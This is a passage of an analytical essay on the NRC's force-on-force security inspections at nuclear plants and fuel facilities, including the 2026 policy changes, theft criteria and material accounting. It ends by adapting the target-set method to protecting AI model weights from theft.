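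Exercises can reveal weaknesses even when the defenders win. In 2012 inspectors made 23 findings at 11 of the 23 plants they tested, though only one exercise ended in the loss of a target set. The Union of Concerned Scientists noted that past findings seemed to involve mistakes such as guards taking the wrong route or reaching their positions too late. In 2025 force-on-force inspections at power plants produced five findings, at least three of which came from something other than a lost exercise.

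A quick victory for the guards can leave weaknesses hidden. The exercises that GAO observed ended once the guards had stopped the attack, so if they stopped it outside, nobody learned whether the guards inside could have done so. The industry's trade association suggested letting the attackers continue in order to test each layer of the defense. NRC officials thought this was worth considering but had not worked out how to do it. It would suit these exercises well, because inspectors could still find out what would have happened at the pump room door if the attackers lost at the fence.

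Licensees also need to learn promptly what went wrong so they can fix it. In the 1990s program, the NRC aimed to issue its reports within 45 days but took 98 on average. It then allowed an average of 51 more days for permanent repairs, so nearly five months could pass before they were due. Plants with severe weaknesses had to put temporary protection in place in the meantime.

Some weaknesses can be found without a mock attack. At one of the four other plants that GAO's security experts visited, curtains hung to reduce sun glare blocked the view from a bullet-resistant guard post, and video equipment stood in front of several of its gun ports.

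## Should the exercise give a verdict, and who should run it?

In February 2026 the NRC's staff proposed that exercises should no longer end with a winner and a loser. The industry wanted to go further and have plants run the exercises themselves. In April the Commission agreed to both, though the second change will come only after 2028. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists objects that plants can bias a test they run themselves.

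### What the staff proposed

The staff made their case in SECY-26-0015, the NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026). They wrote that the terms "effective" and "ineffective" had fostered a "win or lose" mindset and disputes over scenarios. They added that artificial features such as simulations and time-outs can skew the guards' performance. They asked the Commission for three changes to the exercises:

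1. Inspectors would drop the two terms. Losing a whole target set would no longer count as a performance deficiency or lead to a finding by itself, though inspectors could still issue findings for other deficiencies.
2. A licensee could choose to write the scenario. The NRC would pick the target sets, the attackers' lines of approach and the features of the design basis threat to include. The licensee would turn these into a scenario, a mission narrative and a plan for the controllers, which the NRC would review and approve.
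3. Each three-yearly inspection would include two NRC-led exercises. Since January 2026 the NRC had led one and watched one of the licensee's own on a separate visit.

The first change could also end the requirement for a repeat exercise. Under the January procedure, a plant that loses its target set must face another NRC-run exercise. In the staff's new system, the licensee would enter the weakness in its own program for correcting problems, and inspectors would review the correction during routine inspections. The staff do not mention a repeat exercise. Without one, the NRC might not lead another exercise at the plant for three years, although the licensee would still run one itself every year.

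The second change would save inspectors' time. The staff estimated that approving a licensee's scenario would take 32 hours of inspectors' work, compared with 96 hours for writing their own. They expected most or all licensees to use the option.

The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, had suggested something similar in March 2025. By July it wanted the NRC to stop leading exercises at operating plants altogether. According to the NRC staff's background paper, the institute repeated this in September but said it could accept a system in which the agency set a scenario's main features and kept the final say, while the licensee worked out the details. The staff proposed roughly this system.

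The staff also listed drawbacks. Scenario quality might vary from plant to plant, and licensees might have new disputes with the NRC while writing the scenarios. People might also think that the NRC's oversight had become less direct, or that licensees were less accountable for fixing what went wrong. The staff called the last two matters of perception, but the perceptions would be largely accurate, because a licensee has more control over the test when it writes the attack scenario for its own plant and less reason to fear losing when a loss doesn't lead to a finding.

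### What the Commission decided

In *Staff Requirements* (2026), dated April 2, the NRC's Commission approved the first two changes and rejected the third. It also told the staff to move to observing a single licensee-run exercise after the current inspection cycle, a change the staff had not proposed.

| | January 2026 practice | Staff's proposal | Decision for 2026–2028 | Decision for later cycles |
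|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC-led exercises per cycle | One | Two | One | None |
| Licensee-run exercises that the NRC observes | One | None | One | One |
| Who writes the scenario for an NRC-led exercise | NRC | Licensee, if it chooses, with NRC approval | As the staff proposed | Does not apply |
| How inspectors describe the outcome | Effective, ineffective or indeterminate | Weaknesses to correct | Learning and correcting weaknesses | Not specified |
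| Attackers and laser equipment | NRC-approved team, NRC equipment | No change | No change | No longer provided by the NRC |

The staff had wanted two exercises because a single one may end quickly, involve few guards or test only one narrow line of attack. Some in the industry called this a step backwards, since the Commission had already approved in 2024 the reduction to one. The staff had the better argument, since even two wins are weak evidence about a plant's security.

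The memo gives no reasons for going further than the staff and does not record how each of the five commissioners voted. The NRC released a separate voting record, *VR-SECY-26-0015* (2026), on April 3. The agency's public explanation, *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026), mentions that licensees will help develop scenarios and that security inspections will use about half the previous resources, but not that the NRC will stop leading the exercises.

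The staff must explain by June 2028 how they will make the transition, and will do so in an information paper, which does not require the commissioners to vote. The law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) that the Commission no longer treats changes to its reactor oversight program as policy questions unless a majority decides otherwise in a particular case. The end of NRC-led exercises could therefore take effect without another vote.

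The NRC's new *Inspection Procedure 71130 Security* (2026), in effect since July 1, lists the four remaining routine security inspections, including the force-on-force inspection. The NRC issued the detailed procedure for that inspection on June 5 but withholds its text, so outsiders cannot see how inspectors now record the loss of a target set. The older grading method may remain in use alongside the new procedure for a time.

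### Does a verdict get in the way of learning?

Long before 2026, the NRC denied that its exercises were pass/fail tests. Its former chairman Richard Meserve did so in 2003, and its August 2008 fact sheet, *Force-on-Force Security Inspections*, describes the exercises as a means to evaluate and improve security and states that "they are not pass/fail inspections". The agency nevertheless kept recording which side had won, a practice the new policy would end.

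Jeremy Groom, then acting director of the NRC's reactor regulation office, defended the change in the American Nuclear Society's magazine. He argued that without labels, both sides would think more about what they could gain from the exercise and less about whether "the good guys won". This is plausible. A licensee that expects a finding if it loses has a reason to contest every difficult part of the scenario, and arguing does not improve the plant's security. If losing had no penalty, the licensee might accept a harder attack and learn more from it.

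However, the penalty was already small. Under the January procedure, every lost exercise receives a Green finding, the lowest grade, and the staff expected that dropping the finding would save only about two hours of documentation per case. If so mild a penalty produced a win-or-lose culture, pride and reputation were probably a large part of the cause. Whatever the inspectors record, guards will still know whether the attackers reached the pumps.

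The staff modeled the new approach on the exercise program for nuclear emergencies, in which licensees write the scenarios. According to the NRC's *Exercise Evaluation* (2026), inspectors judge how well the licensee conducts the exercise and whether it finds and corrects weaknesses through its own critique. A separate procedure, *Exercise Evaluation–Scenario Review* (2026), allows 10 to 12 hours for checking a scenario beforehand. Borrowing the emphasis on self-criticism is reasonable, because a licensee that cannot see its own mistakes will probably repeat them.

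The comparison with emergency exercises is weaker for the scenarios. In an emergency exercise, staff respond to a simulated accident, and a good scenario lets them show each of their skills. Attackers, unlike accidents, look for weak points such as the least prepared shift, so a good attack scenario has to include things the defenders would rather not face.

The debate also treats as one decision three that the NRC could make separately: whether to record that the attackers completed the target set, what grade to give the licensee, and what the licensee must do next. The staff's argument about artificial conditions applies mainly to the grade. Recording that the attackers disabled both pumps in one exercise does not imply that the plant is insecure. The NRC could keep that record and require a second exercise without giving a grade.

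Without the record, the public would lose its only regular measure of the exercises. The staff told the Commission they would have to change the format of the annual report to Congress because they would no longer formally determine outcomes. The report could still describe weaknesses and repairs, but readers could not compare how often the defenders lost before and after plants took over the exercises.

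This loss also makes one of the Commission's safeguards harder to apply. In its memo, the NRC tells the staff to adjust their oversight promptly if they see significant declines or adverse trends in performance. The staff could look for these in exercise results, but defeats are too rare for the yearly figures to show a trend. Inspectors would get earlier warning if they recorded how many elements the attackers reached and how much time the responders had to spare. These records would be more informative than the old labels and would suit an inspection meant to promote learning.

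### The industry's earlier attempt to take over

Plants nearly began running their own tests about 25 years ago. Lyman recounts that the NRC shut down its first program of mock attacks in the summer of 1998, after the industry, embarrassed by the results, had pressed the agency to close it. David Orrik, the former Navy SEAL who led the program, filed a formal dissent in August, and several colleagues endorsed it. Senior managers refused to change the decision. The dissenters then went to the press, and the publicity forced the NRC to reinstate the program. But the NRC also began a review and decided to write new rules for testing plants.

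The industry proposed that plants conduct their own exercises while the NRC observed. Orrik wrote a second dissent, calling the plan a "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping of whatever the industry decided it could afford". According to Lyman, the agency was about to adopt it anyway when the attacks of September 11, 2001 made it politically impossible to weaken security. In 2005, after a campaign by Edward Markey, then a member of the House of Representatives, Congress passed a law requiring exercises every three years.

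Lyman has campaigned on this issue since before 2001, so his account is a participant's. He writes that the NRC kept the test independent in the 1990s by providing the attackers, but he is probably wrong about who provided them, since the NRC and GAO both report that plants assembled the attacking teams. The old program therefore had its own conflict of interest. However, the NRC chose the scenarios, and the attackers won far more often than they do now, so control over the scenario may matter more than who employs the attackers.

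### What the law requires

The 2005 law added section 170D to the Atomic Energy Act. It requires the Commission to "conduct security evaluations" at least once every three years, including force-on-force exercises that simulate the design basis threat as closely as practicable. The Commission must mitigate any potential conflict of interest that could influence the results of the exercises, as it "determines to be necessary and appropriate". It must also report to two congressional committees each year on the results of each evaluation and any corrective action.

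Lyman calls the planned handover legally dubious and argues, in the Union of Concerned Scientists statement *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), that it creates conflicts of interest that violate the mandate from Congress.

The passage requires the NRC to conduct the *evaluations* but does not expressly require it to run the exercises within them. The NRC might therefore comply by having inspectors watch and judge an exercise that the licensee runs. But Congress passed the law after a dispute over whether the NRC should become an observer, and it would be odd if the law allowed what its supporters wanted to prevent.

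The conflict-of-interest clause is a harder obstacle. The Commission can decide which measures are necessary, but it must still mitigate the conflict. None of the NRC's current safeguards, such as independent attackers, applies to the exercises that licensees run and the NRC observes. If such an exercise becomes the only one that counts toward the three-year requirement, the plan due in 2028 will need other safeguards. The NRC's lawyers had no legal objection to the staff's February paper, but that paper kept the NRC in charge of the exercises, so their opinion does not settle the question.

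### Who directs the attackers?

When the NRC introduced a standing team of attackers in 2004, it considered using its own staff or other federal personnel, but decided to set standards and let the industry supply the team. Wackenhut, the company that managed the attackers, also guarded a number of nuclear plants. Critics saw an obvious conflict of interest, because the company could end up testing its own guards.

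In its 2008 fact sheet, the NRC acknowledged that people might perceive a conflict of interest in Wackenhut's role. It required Wackenhut to keep the attackers separate from the plant guards and barred attackers from exercises at their home sites. The agency also stressed that it designed, ran and evaluated the exercises itself. The attackers did not set the objectives, boundaries or timing, so Wackenhut had limited power to make an attack easier.

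That was a reasonable answer, but it depended on powers that the NRC is now giving up. Licensees can already take over much of the exercise design. After 2028 they will also run the exercise, and the NRC will only evaluate it.

Lyman compares the future exercises to professional wrestling, in which the performers agree on the winner beforehand. The comparison goes too far, since inspectors would probably notice if the attackers lost on purpose. But a licensee can make a test easier without fixing the result. It can hold the exercise in a week when its best shift is on duty, choose an attack route that its guards have often practiced defending, or hire attackers who are competent but unimaginative. Inspectors would see the guards perform well, and could easily fail to notice that nobody had tried a harder attack.

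Groom answered that licensees know their plants better than the NRC does and can make scenarios more realistic. They could, for example, point out that a door takes four minutes to breach, not the one minute assumed in the scenario. They could also point out a door that the inspectors have overlooked, but they have less reason to do so. Groom also said that the NRC would still choose the target. That is the arrangement for 2026–2028, but the Commission's memo does not specify who will choose the target afterwards.

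The NRC may already have evidence on whether licensees' exercises are easier than its own. Its inspectors have watched licensees' exercises since 2014, at 20 or so plants a year, so they have probably seen about 200. In the NRC's own exercises, the defenders have recently lost about one a year, or roughly 3 percent. If the licensees' exercises were equally hard, the defenders would have lost about six of the 200. If they lost none, the licensees' exercises are almost certainly easier. The NRC does not appear to have published this comparison, and should do so before the handover.

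The Commission has also asked the staff to cut the cost of observation by sending fewer inspectors, using more technology and watching only a sample of the responders, attackers and controllers. Cameras might show inspectors more than they could see in person. But cutting the cost of observation is risky, because it will be the NRC's main protection against a poor test once the licensee controls the rest of the exercise.

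### A limit on how difficult an attack can be

The staff also told the Commission about two changes that did not need its approval. One is a scoring method that limits how many features of the design basis threat a single scenario can combine. A working group from the NRC, the Department of Defense and the Department of Energy recommended adapting the Department of Energy's Graded Adversary Scenario Scoring Matrix for this purpose. The industry would write the NRC's version, and the staff would evaluate it before endorsing it.

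The details are not public, but a scoring method of this kind could work as follows. Each feature of an attack gets a number of points, and the total for a scenario may not exceed a set limit:

| Feature | Invented points |
|---|---|
| Vehicle bomb | 4 |
| Help from an insider | 3 |
| Two teams attacking separately | 2 |
| Heavy explosives for breaching walls | 2 |

If the limit is 7, a scenario can combine any two of these features, or three if it leaves out the bomb. A plant could therefore win every permitted exercise and still be unable to stop an attack that scores 9, such as one in which a bomb explodes at one gate while an insider lets two teams in at another. The NRC could test every feature over several inspections, but never this combination. With one exercise every three years, it would need six years to cover all four features once.

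The staff gave two reasons for limiting combinations. A limit would keep scenarios "reasonable for a private security force to defend against" and direct exercises toward the features that intelligence suggests are most probable. But the Commission had already considered what private guards could manage when it removed two weapons from the design basis threat. Limiting combinations for the same reason makes the test easier again, while the regulation still requires plants to defeat the whole threat. The second reason is better, since inspectors have very few exercises and should not use them on bizarre attacks. But attackers who have studied a plant will choose whatever combination it handles worst, even if few other attackers would use it.

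A scoring method could still improve the exercises. Outsiders cannot tell whether a plant defeated a hard attack or an easy one, and the NRC could publish the range of scores without revealing any scenario's details. A shared scale should also reduce arguments about whether an attack is too demanding. However, the staff described a maximum score but no minimum. While the NRC chooses the features of the attack, it can keep the score close to the maximum. If licensees choose them after 2028, they will have an incentive to choose easier attacks unless the NRC also sets a minimum.

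The staff acknowledged that the limit might lead people to think exercises do not test the full threat. For any scenario at the limit, they would be right. A win would show that the guards had beaten an attack of a certain difficulty, but arguing that they could beat the worst attack the regulation covers would require other evidence.

### Tactics that the exercises will leave out

Second, exercises will no longer test certain tactics that are hard to simulate. The NRC staff's example is the unattended opening, a narrow pathway through a security boundary. A drain under the fence might be one. The staff reported that such tactics had produced unrealistic simulations and unfair fights, and the industry added that they had led to indeterminate outcomes.

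Suppose that mock attackers cannot safely crawl through a working drain, so the controllers make them wait ten minutes and then let them appear inside the fence. The guards would have had no chance to hear them in the pipe or catch them climbing out. If the attackers then won, the result would depend mostly on the controllers' assumption that real attackers could get through the drain unnoticed in ten minutes.

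Leaving the drain out of the exercise avoids this problem, but the plant still has to defend it. Engineers could answer much of the question by testing separately whether a person carrying explosives fits through the pipe, how long cutting the grille at the end takes, and whether a sensor detects the cutting. An exercise could then start from those measurements. If nobody does this, a win for the defenders shows nothing about attackers who come through the drain, and a well-informed attacker might choose the drain for that reason.

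The staff plan to rely on other security inspections to check such pathways, but the NRC is cutting those too. Regional inspectors will choose at least four samples a year from eight areas, including access control, equipment, training and target sets. The staff conceded that this flexibility could leave some areas without regular inspections.

According to the NRC, inspectors previously checked a sample of target sets for completeness and accuracy in a separate inspection every three years. An exercise cannot replace that check, because it takes the target set as given. The old inspection normally took about nine hours, so the NRC saves little time by no longer requiring it every three years.

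## How does the criterion change when the attacker wants to steal material?

Saboteurs at a power plant succeed once they disable the last element of a target set. Thieves have to reach the material, take enough of it and get away, so guards who lose the fight at the vault can still stop them at the fence.

The NRC licenses two facilities that must defend against theft as well as sabotage: BWX Technologies in Lynchburg, Virginia, and Nuclear Fuel Services in Erwin, Tennessee. They make fuel for government reactors and process uranium for commercial ones, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Force-on-Force Security Inspections of Fuel Cycle Facilities* (2018).

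The public description of the assumed thieves is almost identical to that of the saboteurs. *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope*, in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), describes both as well-trained people who are willing to kill or be killed. Both may have automatic weapons, explosives, vehicles and help from an insider, and may combine their assault with a vehicle bomb. The main difference is that the thieves aim to steal a "formula quantity" of weapons-usable material.

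### How much material counts as theft?

A formula quantity is 5,000 grams or more, according to the eCFR's *§ 73.2 Definitions*, which gives this formula:

grams = (grams of uranium-235) + 2.5 × (grams of uranium-233 + grams of plutonium)

Uranium-235 counts toward a formula quantity only if it makes up at least 20 percent of the uranium that contains it. The threshold is 5 kilograms of this uranium-235, 2 kilograms of plutonium, or a combination such as 3 kilograms of uranium-235 and 0.8 kilograms of plutonium. Thieves would need about 5.6 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent, or 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20 percent. No amount of uranium enriched to 19 percent is a formula quantity, though less strict rules protect it.

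The threshold defines the theft that a site must be able to prevent, but it does not make smaller thefts acceptable. Under the NRC's rules, guards must also intercept anyone leaving with special nuclear material (plutonium, uranium-233 or enriched uranium), with no minimum amount. An exercise could therefore count the loss of any material as a failure, or only the loss of a formula quantity.

A threshold based on quantity produces something like target sets. Suppose the threshold is 5 kilograms of uranium-235, and a vault holds four containers with 3, 2, 2 and 1 kilograms. The attackers can reach the threshold by taking the largest container and either 2-kilogram container, or by taking everything except the largest. The guards succeed if they keep more than 3 of the 8 kilograms, whichever containers those are in.

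Thieves could also collect the material from several buildings. The Department of Energy (DOE), which protects the government's own nuclear material, calls this roll-up. DOE (1988) required its sites to analyze whether thieves could accumulate a top-category amount by robbing several places that each held less. Under DOE's *Physical Protection Program* (2021), a site where this was credible had to protect the smaller amounts at the higher level. DOE's *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026), which replaced the 2021 order in August, keeps the concept but lets a designated federal official decide which scenarios a site must analyze. The new order does not apply to the two fuel facilities, because the NRC regulates them.

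### Denial, containment and recovery

Defenders can try to keep thieves away from the material (denial), keep them from leaving with it (containment), or get it back after they have left (recovery).

DOE has used versions of these terms for decades. Its 1988 order required sites to document "exclusion, containment, and neutralization strategies", where exclusion presumably means denial. DOE (2003) treated recovery as the fallback, since it listed the pursuit of thieves "should containment fail" among the topics for discussion. *10 CFR 73.37 vs. DOE CRDs* (2026), a comparison of NRC and DOE rules by the federal transport agency PHMSA, included denial and recovery in the mission of DOE's guards.

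The NRC's rules for the fuel facilities require much the same things without using these names. Under the eCFR's *§ 73.45 Performance capabilities for fixed site physical protection systems*, a licensee must prevent unauthorized entry to the areas where it keeps the material, which amounts to denial, and unauthorized removal of the material, which amounts to containment. Guards must stand between the attackers and the material, and intercept anyone who comes out with it. The eCFR also requires the inner barrier around the site to delay people trying to get out.

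Containment is not enough if the attackers can do serious harm without leaving. They might try to set off a crude nuclear device inside the building or scatter the material with explosives, and sealing the exits would do very little to prevent either. For material that attackers could misuse this way, the defense has to be denial, and an exercise should count as lost once the attackers have had enough time with the material to use it.

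The NRC requires its licensees to prevent both entry and removal, so containment alone should never be enough at the two fuel facilities. DOE leaves the strategy to each site's security plan, which a federal official approves. DOE's August 2026 order bases protection on the consequences of loss or sabotage, but outsiders cannot tell from the order which materials a particular site protects by denial.

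The NRC has a stricter rule for material that someone could use directly to make a nuclear explosive. Unless the material is in alloys or finished fuel, the licensee must keep it in a vault when not processing it. The vault must delay thieves until responders who can defeat the design basis threat arrive. A single blast must not open the vault, unless the blast also makes the material impossible to remove. Rubble may stop a thief from taking uranium, although it would help a saboteur who wants to disable a pump.

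Even this rule requires only enough delay to prevent *removal*. A vault could meet the rule and still give attackers several minutes alone with the material before they could remove it. The general duty to prevent entry would have to cover that danger.

### How the timelines compare

In the earlier worked example, the attack's five steps take 360 seconds in total, and the responders need 200 seconds to arrive after an alarm. Suppose the fifth step ends with the attackers opening a vault. They then need 90 seconds to load the material and another 150 to leave the site.

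| Where the first alarm comes | Seconds until they reach the material | Seconds until they leave the site | In time for denial? | In time for containment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of step 3 | 270 | 510 | Yes | Yes |
| Start of step 4 | 180 | 420 | No | Yes |
| Start of step 5 | 60 | 300 | No | Yes |
| Opening of the vault | 0 | 240 | No | Yes |
| Start of the escape | None | 150 | No | No |

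If the goal is containment, the sensors at steps 4 and 5 become useful, and the probability of interruption rises from 0.96 to 0.998. If the responders still win 80 percent of their fights, effectiveness rises only from 0.77 to 0.80. Effectiveness could fall, because the responders now must cover every exit instead of one vault door.

Containment helps more if it gives the defenders a second chance to stop the attackers. Out of 100 attacks, the guards in the example stop about 77 before the attackers reach the vault. Suppose a separate group at the fence stops 10 of the other 23, and the police later recover the material in 3 of the 13 cases where the attackers escape.

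| Goal | Attacks defeated | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | 77 | 23 |
| Containment | 87 | 13 |
| Recovery | 90 | 10 |

The guards' performance is the same in every row, so a site could more than halve its reported failure rate just by changing the criterion. Anyone who publishes such a rate should also say which point the attackers had to reach.

After sabotage, operators can use the remaining time to restore cooling, whereas after a theft, guards can use it to stop the attackers. Each attacker they stop leaves fewer people to carry the material, although a single survivor could carry 5 kilograms. Delaying the attackers also helps if the police are on their way, and the NRC requires guards at these facilities to do so until outside help arrives.

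Recovery is the least reliable of the three because the thieves may split up, hide the material or hand it to someone else. It is also the hardest to test because the pursuit leaves the site and involves people who do not work for the licensee. DOE requires its contractors to have procedures for pursuing suspects across jurisdictions, but having a procedure is much weaker evidence that recovery would work than a successful exercise.

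### Theft in small amounts

An employee with access to the material could avoid a fight by stealing a little at a time. The NRC requires at least two people to be present in any area where a licensee keeps weapons-usable material. Everyone who leaves such an area must normally go through two separate searches. A team of at least two people who are not allowed into the area must search everything that comes out of it, including trash and tools.

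Small amounts are harder to find in a search, but a thief who takes them has to get through more searches. If each theft involved two searches, and each search had only a 10 percent chance of finding the material, the thief would have a 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 chance of getting through both. The chance of doing so 20 times would be 0.81²⁰, or about 1.5 percent. This assumes that the searches are independent. A hiding place that defeats the detector once may defeat it every time, and a guard who is helping the thief will let the material through every time.

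Material accounting provides a different kind of protection. The licensee compares the amount of material it should have with the amount it can measure or count. The eCFR's *Formula Quantities of Strategic Special Nuclear Material* sets these requirements, among others, for the most directly usable material:

| What the licensee checks | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Material in process | At least a 95 percent chance of detecting a sudden loss of 5 kilograms within three working days |
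| Sealed or otherwise secured items in a vault | At least a 99 percent chance of detecting losses that total 5 kilograms within 30 days |
| The whole inventory | A physical count at least every six months |

The kilograms here are "formula kilograms", weighted in the same way as a formula quantity.

Slow theft is hard to detect because no measurement is exact. After each inventory, the licensee must investigate a shortage or surplus of highly enriched uranium if it exceeds both 300 grams of uranium-235 and three times the standard error (the typical size of the measurement error). Suppose a facility's standard error is 0.8 kilograms, so the limit is 2.4 kilograms. An employee who steals 1.5 kilograms between inventories stays below the limit each time.

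The licensee can detect the thefts by adding up the results. After three inventories, 4.5 kilograms are missing. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the total is 0.8 times the square root of three, or about 1.4 kilograms. The loss is more than three times the standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But by then 18 months have passed, and the thief has almost a formula quantity.

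The NRC therefore requires licensees to look for patterns over time as well as single large losses. At each stage of processing, they must also investigate discrepancies as small as 25 grams if measurement error is unlikely to explain them. A scale that always reads slightly low could produce the same pattern as repeated small thefts, so licensees must find and correct such biases to avoid mistaking one for the other.

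A thief might also falsify the records. The accounting system must be able to detect falsification by any one employee. It must also be able to detect collusion between someone with accounting duties and someone who has responsibility or control in both security and accounting. The rule does not require it to detect a larger conspiracy.

If a licensee estimates that it has suddenly lost more than 5 formula kilograms, it must normally suspend the related processing and notify the NRC within 24 hours. It must also be able to check quickly whether a claim of theft is true. By the time accounting reveals a loss, the thief has probably left, so accounting helps mainly with recovering the material and preventing further thefts. Accounting works only because stolen uranium is missing afterwards, whereas copied data is still in place.

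### How the NRC judges exercises at these sites

The NRC runs force-on-force inspections at the fuel facilities every three years. In 2018 each inspection took three separate weeks, one more than at a power plant, and included two exercises. Inspectors used the extra week to analyze what attackers might target. The NRC Office of the Inspector General found that 13 of 23 NRC staff, advisers and licensee staff considered the extra week unnecessary, and at one inspection the analysis took only six hours.

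The attackers in 2018 were volunteers from DOE's guard forces. This arrangement looks more independent than the one at power plants, where the industry manages the attackers.

The licensees also hold their own exercises. Under the eCFR's *Physical Protection Requirements at Fixed Sites*, each shift must normally have one every four months, and a third of these must be force-on-force. A licensee must use its exercises to show that it can respond to attempted theft, and the NRC must observe one force-on-force exercise a year. The NRC completed one of these observations and one force-on-force inspection of its own across the two sites in 2025.

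The NRC publicly describes the guards' task at these sites as preventing sabotage, theft or diversion, and it applies the same outcome labels as at power plants. The labels fit theft poorly, because a "marginal" result might mean that the thieves entered the vault, took less than a formula quantity, or carried the material as far as the fence. The NRC's annual report defines an ineffective exercise loosely, without mentioning target sets, perhaps partly to cover theft as well.

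The NRC combines the results from fuel facilities with those from power plants, but the two defeats in its report on 2025 were almost certainly at power plants. Both led to Green findings, and the NRC grades violations at fuel facilities by severity level, from I (most serious) to IV, rather than by color. The three violations it recorded at fuel facilities in 2025 were all at level IV and concerned access control.

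The NRC withholds the details of those violations and its procedure for the exercises, Inspection Procedure 96001. It also has classification rules for the details of the theft threat, and after it changed them in 2016, its staff disagreed about whether the database of laser hits from the exercises contained classified information. An outsider cannot tell how much material the mock thieves must take to win, or whether they win at the vault or at the fence.

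In February 2026, NRC staff told the Commission that they would pursue the changes planned for power plants at fuel facilities as well, where appropriate. They would coordinate with the two companies and with Naval Reactors, the government office responsible for the Navy's nuclear propulsion. If a fuel facility's licensee writes its own scenario, it could make the exercise easier to pass by requiring the thieves to get past the fence instead of just into the vault, so the NRC should set that end point itself.

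## What would a target set be for model weights?

A thief can copy model weights and leave the originals in place, so an analyst deriving target sets for them has to change the fault tree's top event to an unauthorized party holding a usable copy.

Much of the work on this kind of theft builds on *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organization RAND. The report sets out five categories of attacker and five matching levels of security. Neither RAND nor the groups that have since developed its levels appear to use target sets, so the analysis below is a new adaptation of the NRC's method.

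### What makes a copy usable

A copy is usable if it is complete enough to work and the thief can decrypt it. Running the model also takes computing power, software and knowledge of the model's architecture (how its numbers fit together). A developer might want to count the architecture as another element of every target set. In theory, the developer could then keep the model safe by protecting only the architecture, just as the invented plant could rely on its diesel pump.

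It would usually be a mistake to count a thief's need for the model's architecture, computing power or software as part of a target set. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights, because an engineer can carry it in their head, many employees need to know it, and a thief might infer it from the structure of the weights. A thief can buy computing power, and RAND estimated in 2024 that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). Skilled programmers can write the software. The NRC's proposed rule would credit an operator action only if attackers could not interfere with it. A developer needs a similar test, which would include an obstacle in a target set only if there is good reason to think the thief could not get past it.

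The theft should count as successful once the thief has a copy of the weights, even if the thief never runs the model. The developer probably cannot see what happens on the thief's computers, and it cannot take the copy back. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

This end state leaves out some other harms, such as attackers deleting or tampering with the weights, customers misusing the model through the developer's ordinary service, or someone training an imitation on the model's answers. RAND treats imitation as part of the same problem, but an imitator ends up with different weights and perhaps a weaker model, so it makes more sense to analyze that loss in a separate fault tree. Reconstructing the real weights from the answers would count, because the result would be a usable copy.

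### Part of a model, or an older version

A thief may not need all of the weights. Suppose a model takes up 1,000 gigabytes and stores each weight in 16 bits. RAND notes that models still perform decently with 4 bits per weight, which would shrink this one to 250 gigabytes. Many models also consist of groups of weights called "experts", only some of which are active at a time, and RAND thinks that as little as a quarter of such a model might provide dangerous capabilities. If both reductions worked together, about 63 gigabytes, or 6 percent of the original, would be enough.

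RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the effective size of the weights is at most a tenth of their actual size, and preferably less. It doubts that 1 percent of the weights would be of much use, but warns that this could change.

A fixed quantity works better as a threshold for uranium than for weights. Thieves who steal two containers with 2 kilograms each have 4 kilograms, but thieves who copy the same quarter of a model twice still have only a quarter. Some parts of a model may also matter much more than others. A developer could instead set its threshold by experiment. It would compress its own model, remove parts of it, and test whether what remained still had the capabilities worth protecting. The threshold would be the smallest version that did, with a generous margin in case a thief found a better way to shrink the model.

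The same test can show whether an older version counts. Developers save versions of a model, called checkpoints, as they train it. A checkpoint saved near the end of training may be almost as capable as the finished model, and one saved before the developer trained the model to refuse harmful requests might be more useful to a thief than the finished model.

Developers already use capabilities to decide which models need protection. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organization METR, compares the policies that leading AI developers have published. The original version, from August 2024, noted that every policy studied committed the developer to securing the weights of models with more concerning capabilities. A developer with such a policy could apply its capability threshold to each checkpoint as well as to the finished model. If an old checkpoint would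 cross the threshold, its theft should count as a failure, even if the developer no longer uses it.

Checkpoints can also be removed from the target sets. RAND sees no value in guarding copies of a model that anyone can download, and a secret model that is no better than a public one is hardly worth more effort. A developer would therefore have to keep its target sets up to date, much as a nuclear plant must when it moves a pump.

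### The target sets of an invented developer

An invented developer stores two copies of its weights and encrypts both with the same key. To run the model, it decrypts the weights into the memory of its accelerators, the chips that do the calculations. An element counts as lost when a thief obtains its contents, even though the developer still has them. The fault tree gives:

usable copy = [(copy 1 taken or copy 2 taken) and key taken] or memory taken

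The minimal cut sets, and so the target sets, are {copy 1, key}, {copy 2, key} and {memory}.

The defenders must protect the memory, because it is a target set on its own, and either the key or both stored copies. Of the 16 possible combinations of taken and untaken elements, 11 give the thief a usable copy. The invented plant with two pumps and two power supplies also had four elements, but it lost cooling in only seven of the 16 combinations.

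Suppose that a thief has a 5 percent chance of obtaining each element and that these chances are independent. The chance of obtaining at least one stored copy is 9.75 percent, and the chance of also having the key is a twentieth of that, or about 0.5 percent. Adding the memory brings the total to about 5.5 percent. Nearly all the risk comes from the memory, so most changes to the stored copies achieve little:

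| Change | Chance that the thief gets a usable copy |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5 percent |
| Delete copy 2 | 5.2 percent |
| Halve the risk to the memory | 3.0 percent |
| Give the memory a second, independent protection with a 5 percent chance of failing | 0.7 percent |
| Leave an unencrypted copy on a laptop, with a 5 percent chance of theft | 10.2 percent |

The fourth row is roughly what chip designers are trying to achieve. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) points out that the weights have to be unencrypted while the chip computes with them. Under this draft standard, the weights would arrive encrypted and be decrypted only inside the accelerator, which could deny its host computer access. The accelerator would also need protection against physical tampering, and might erase its contents if it detected any. A thief would then have to get at the memory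 *and* defeat the chip's protection, so the target set {memory} would gain a second element.

Current chips do not fully justify that credit. According to Thiergart and colleagues, the memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators depends on a protected area in the host computer's processor, and commercial chipmakers do not claim that their chips withstand physical attacks. If a single break-in at the host could defeat both elements, the analyst should count them as one. The invented plant had the same problem, because its backup pump ran on one of the power supplies that the attackers were going to destroy.

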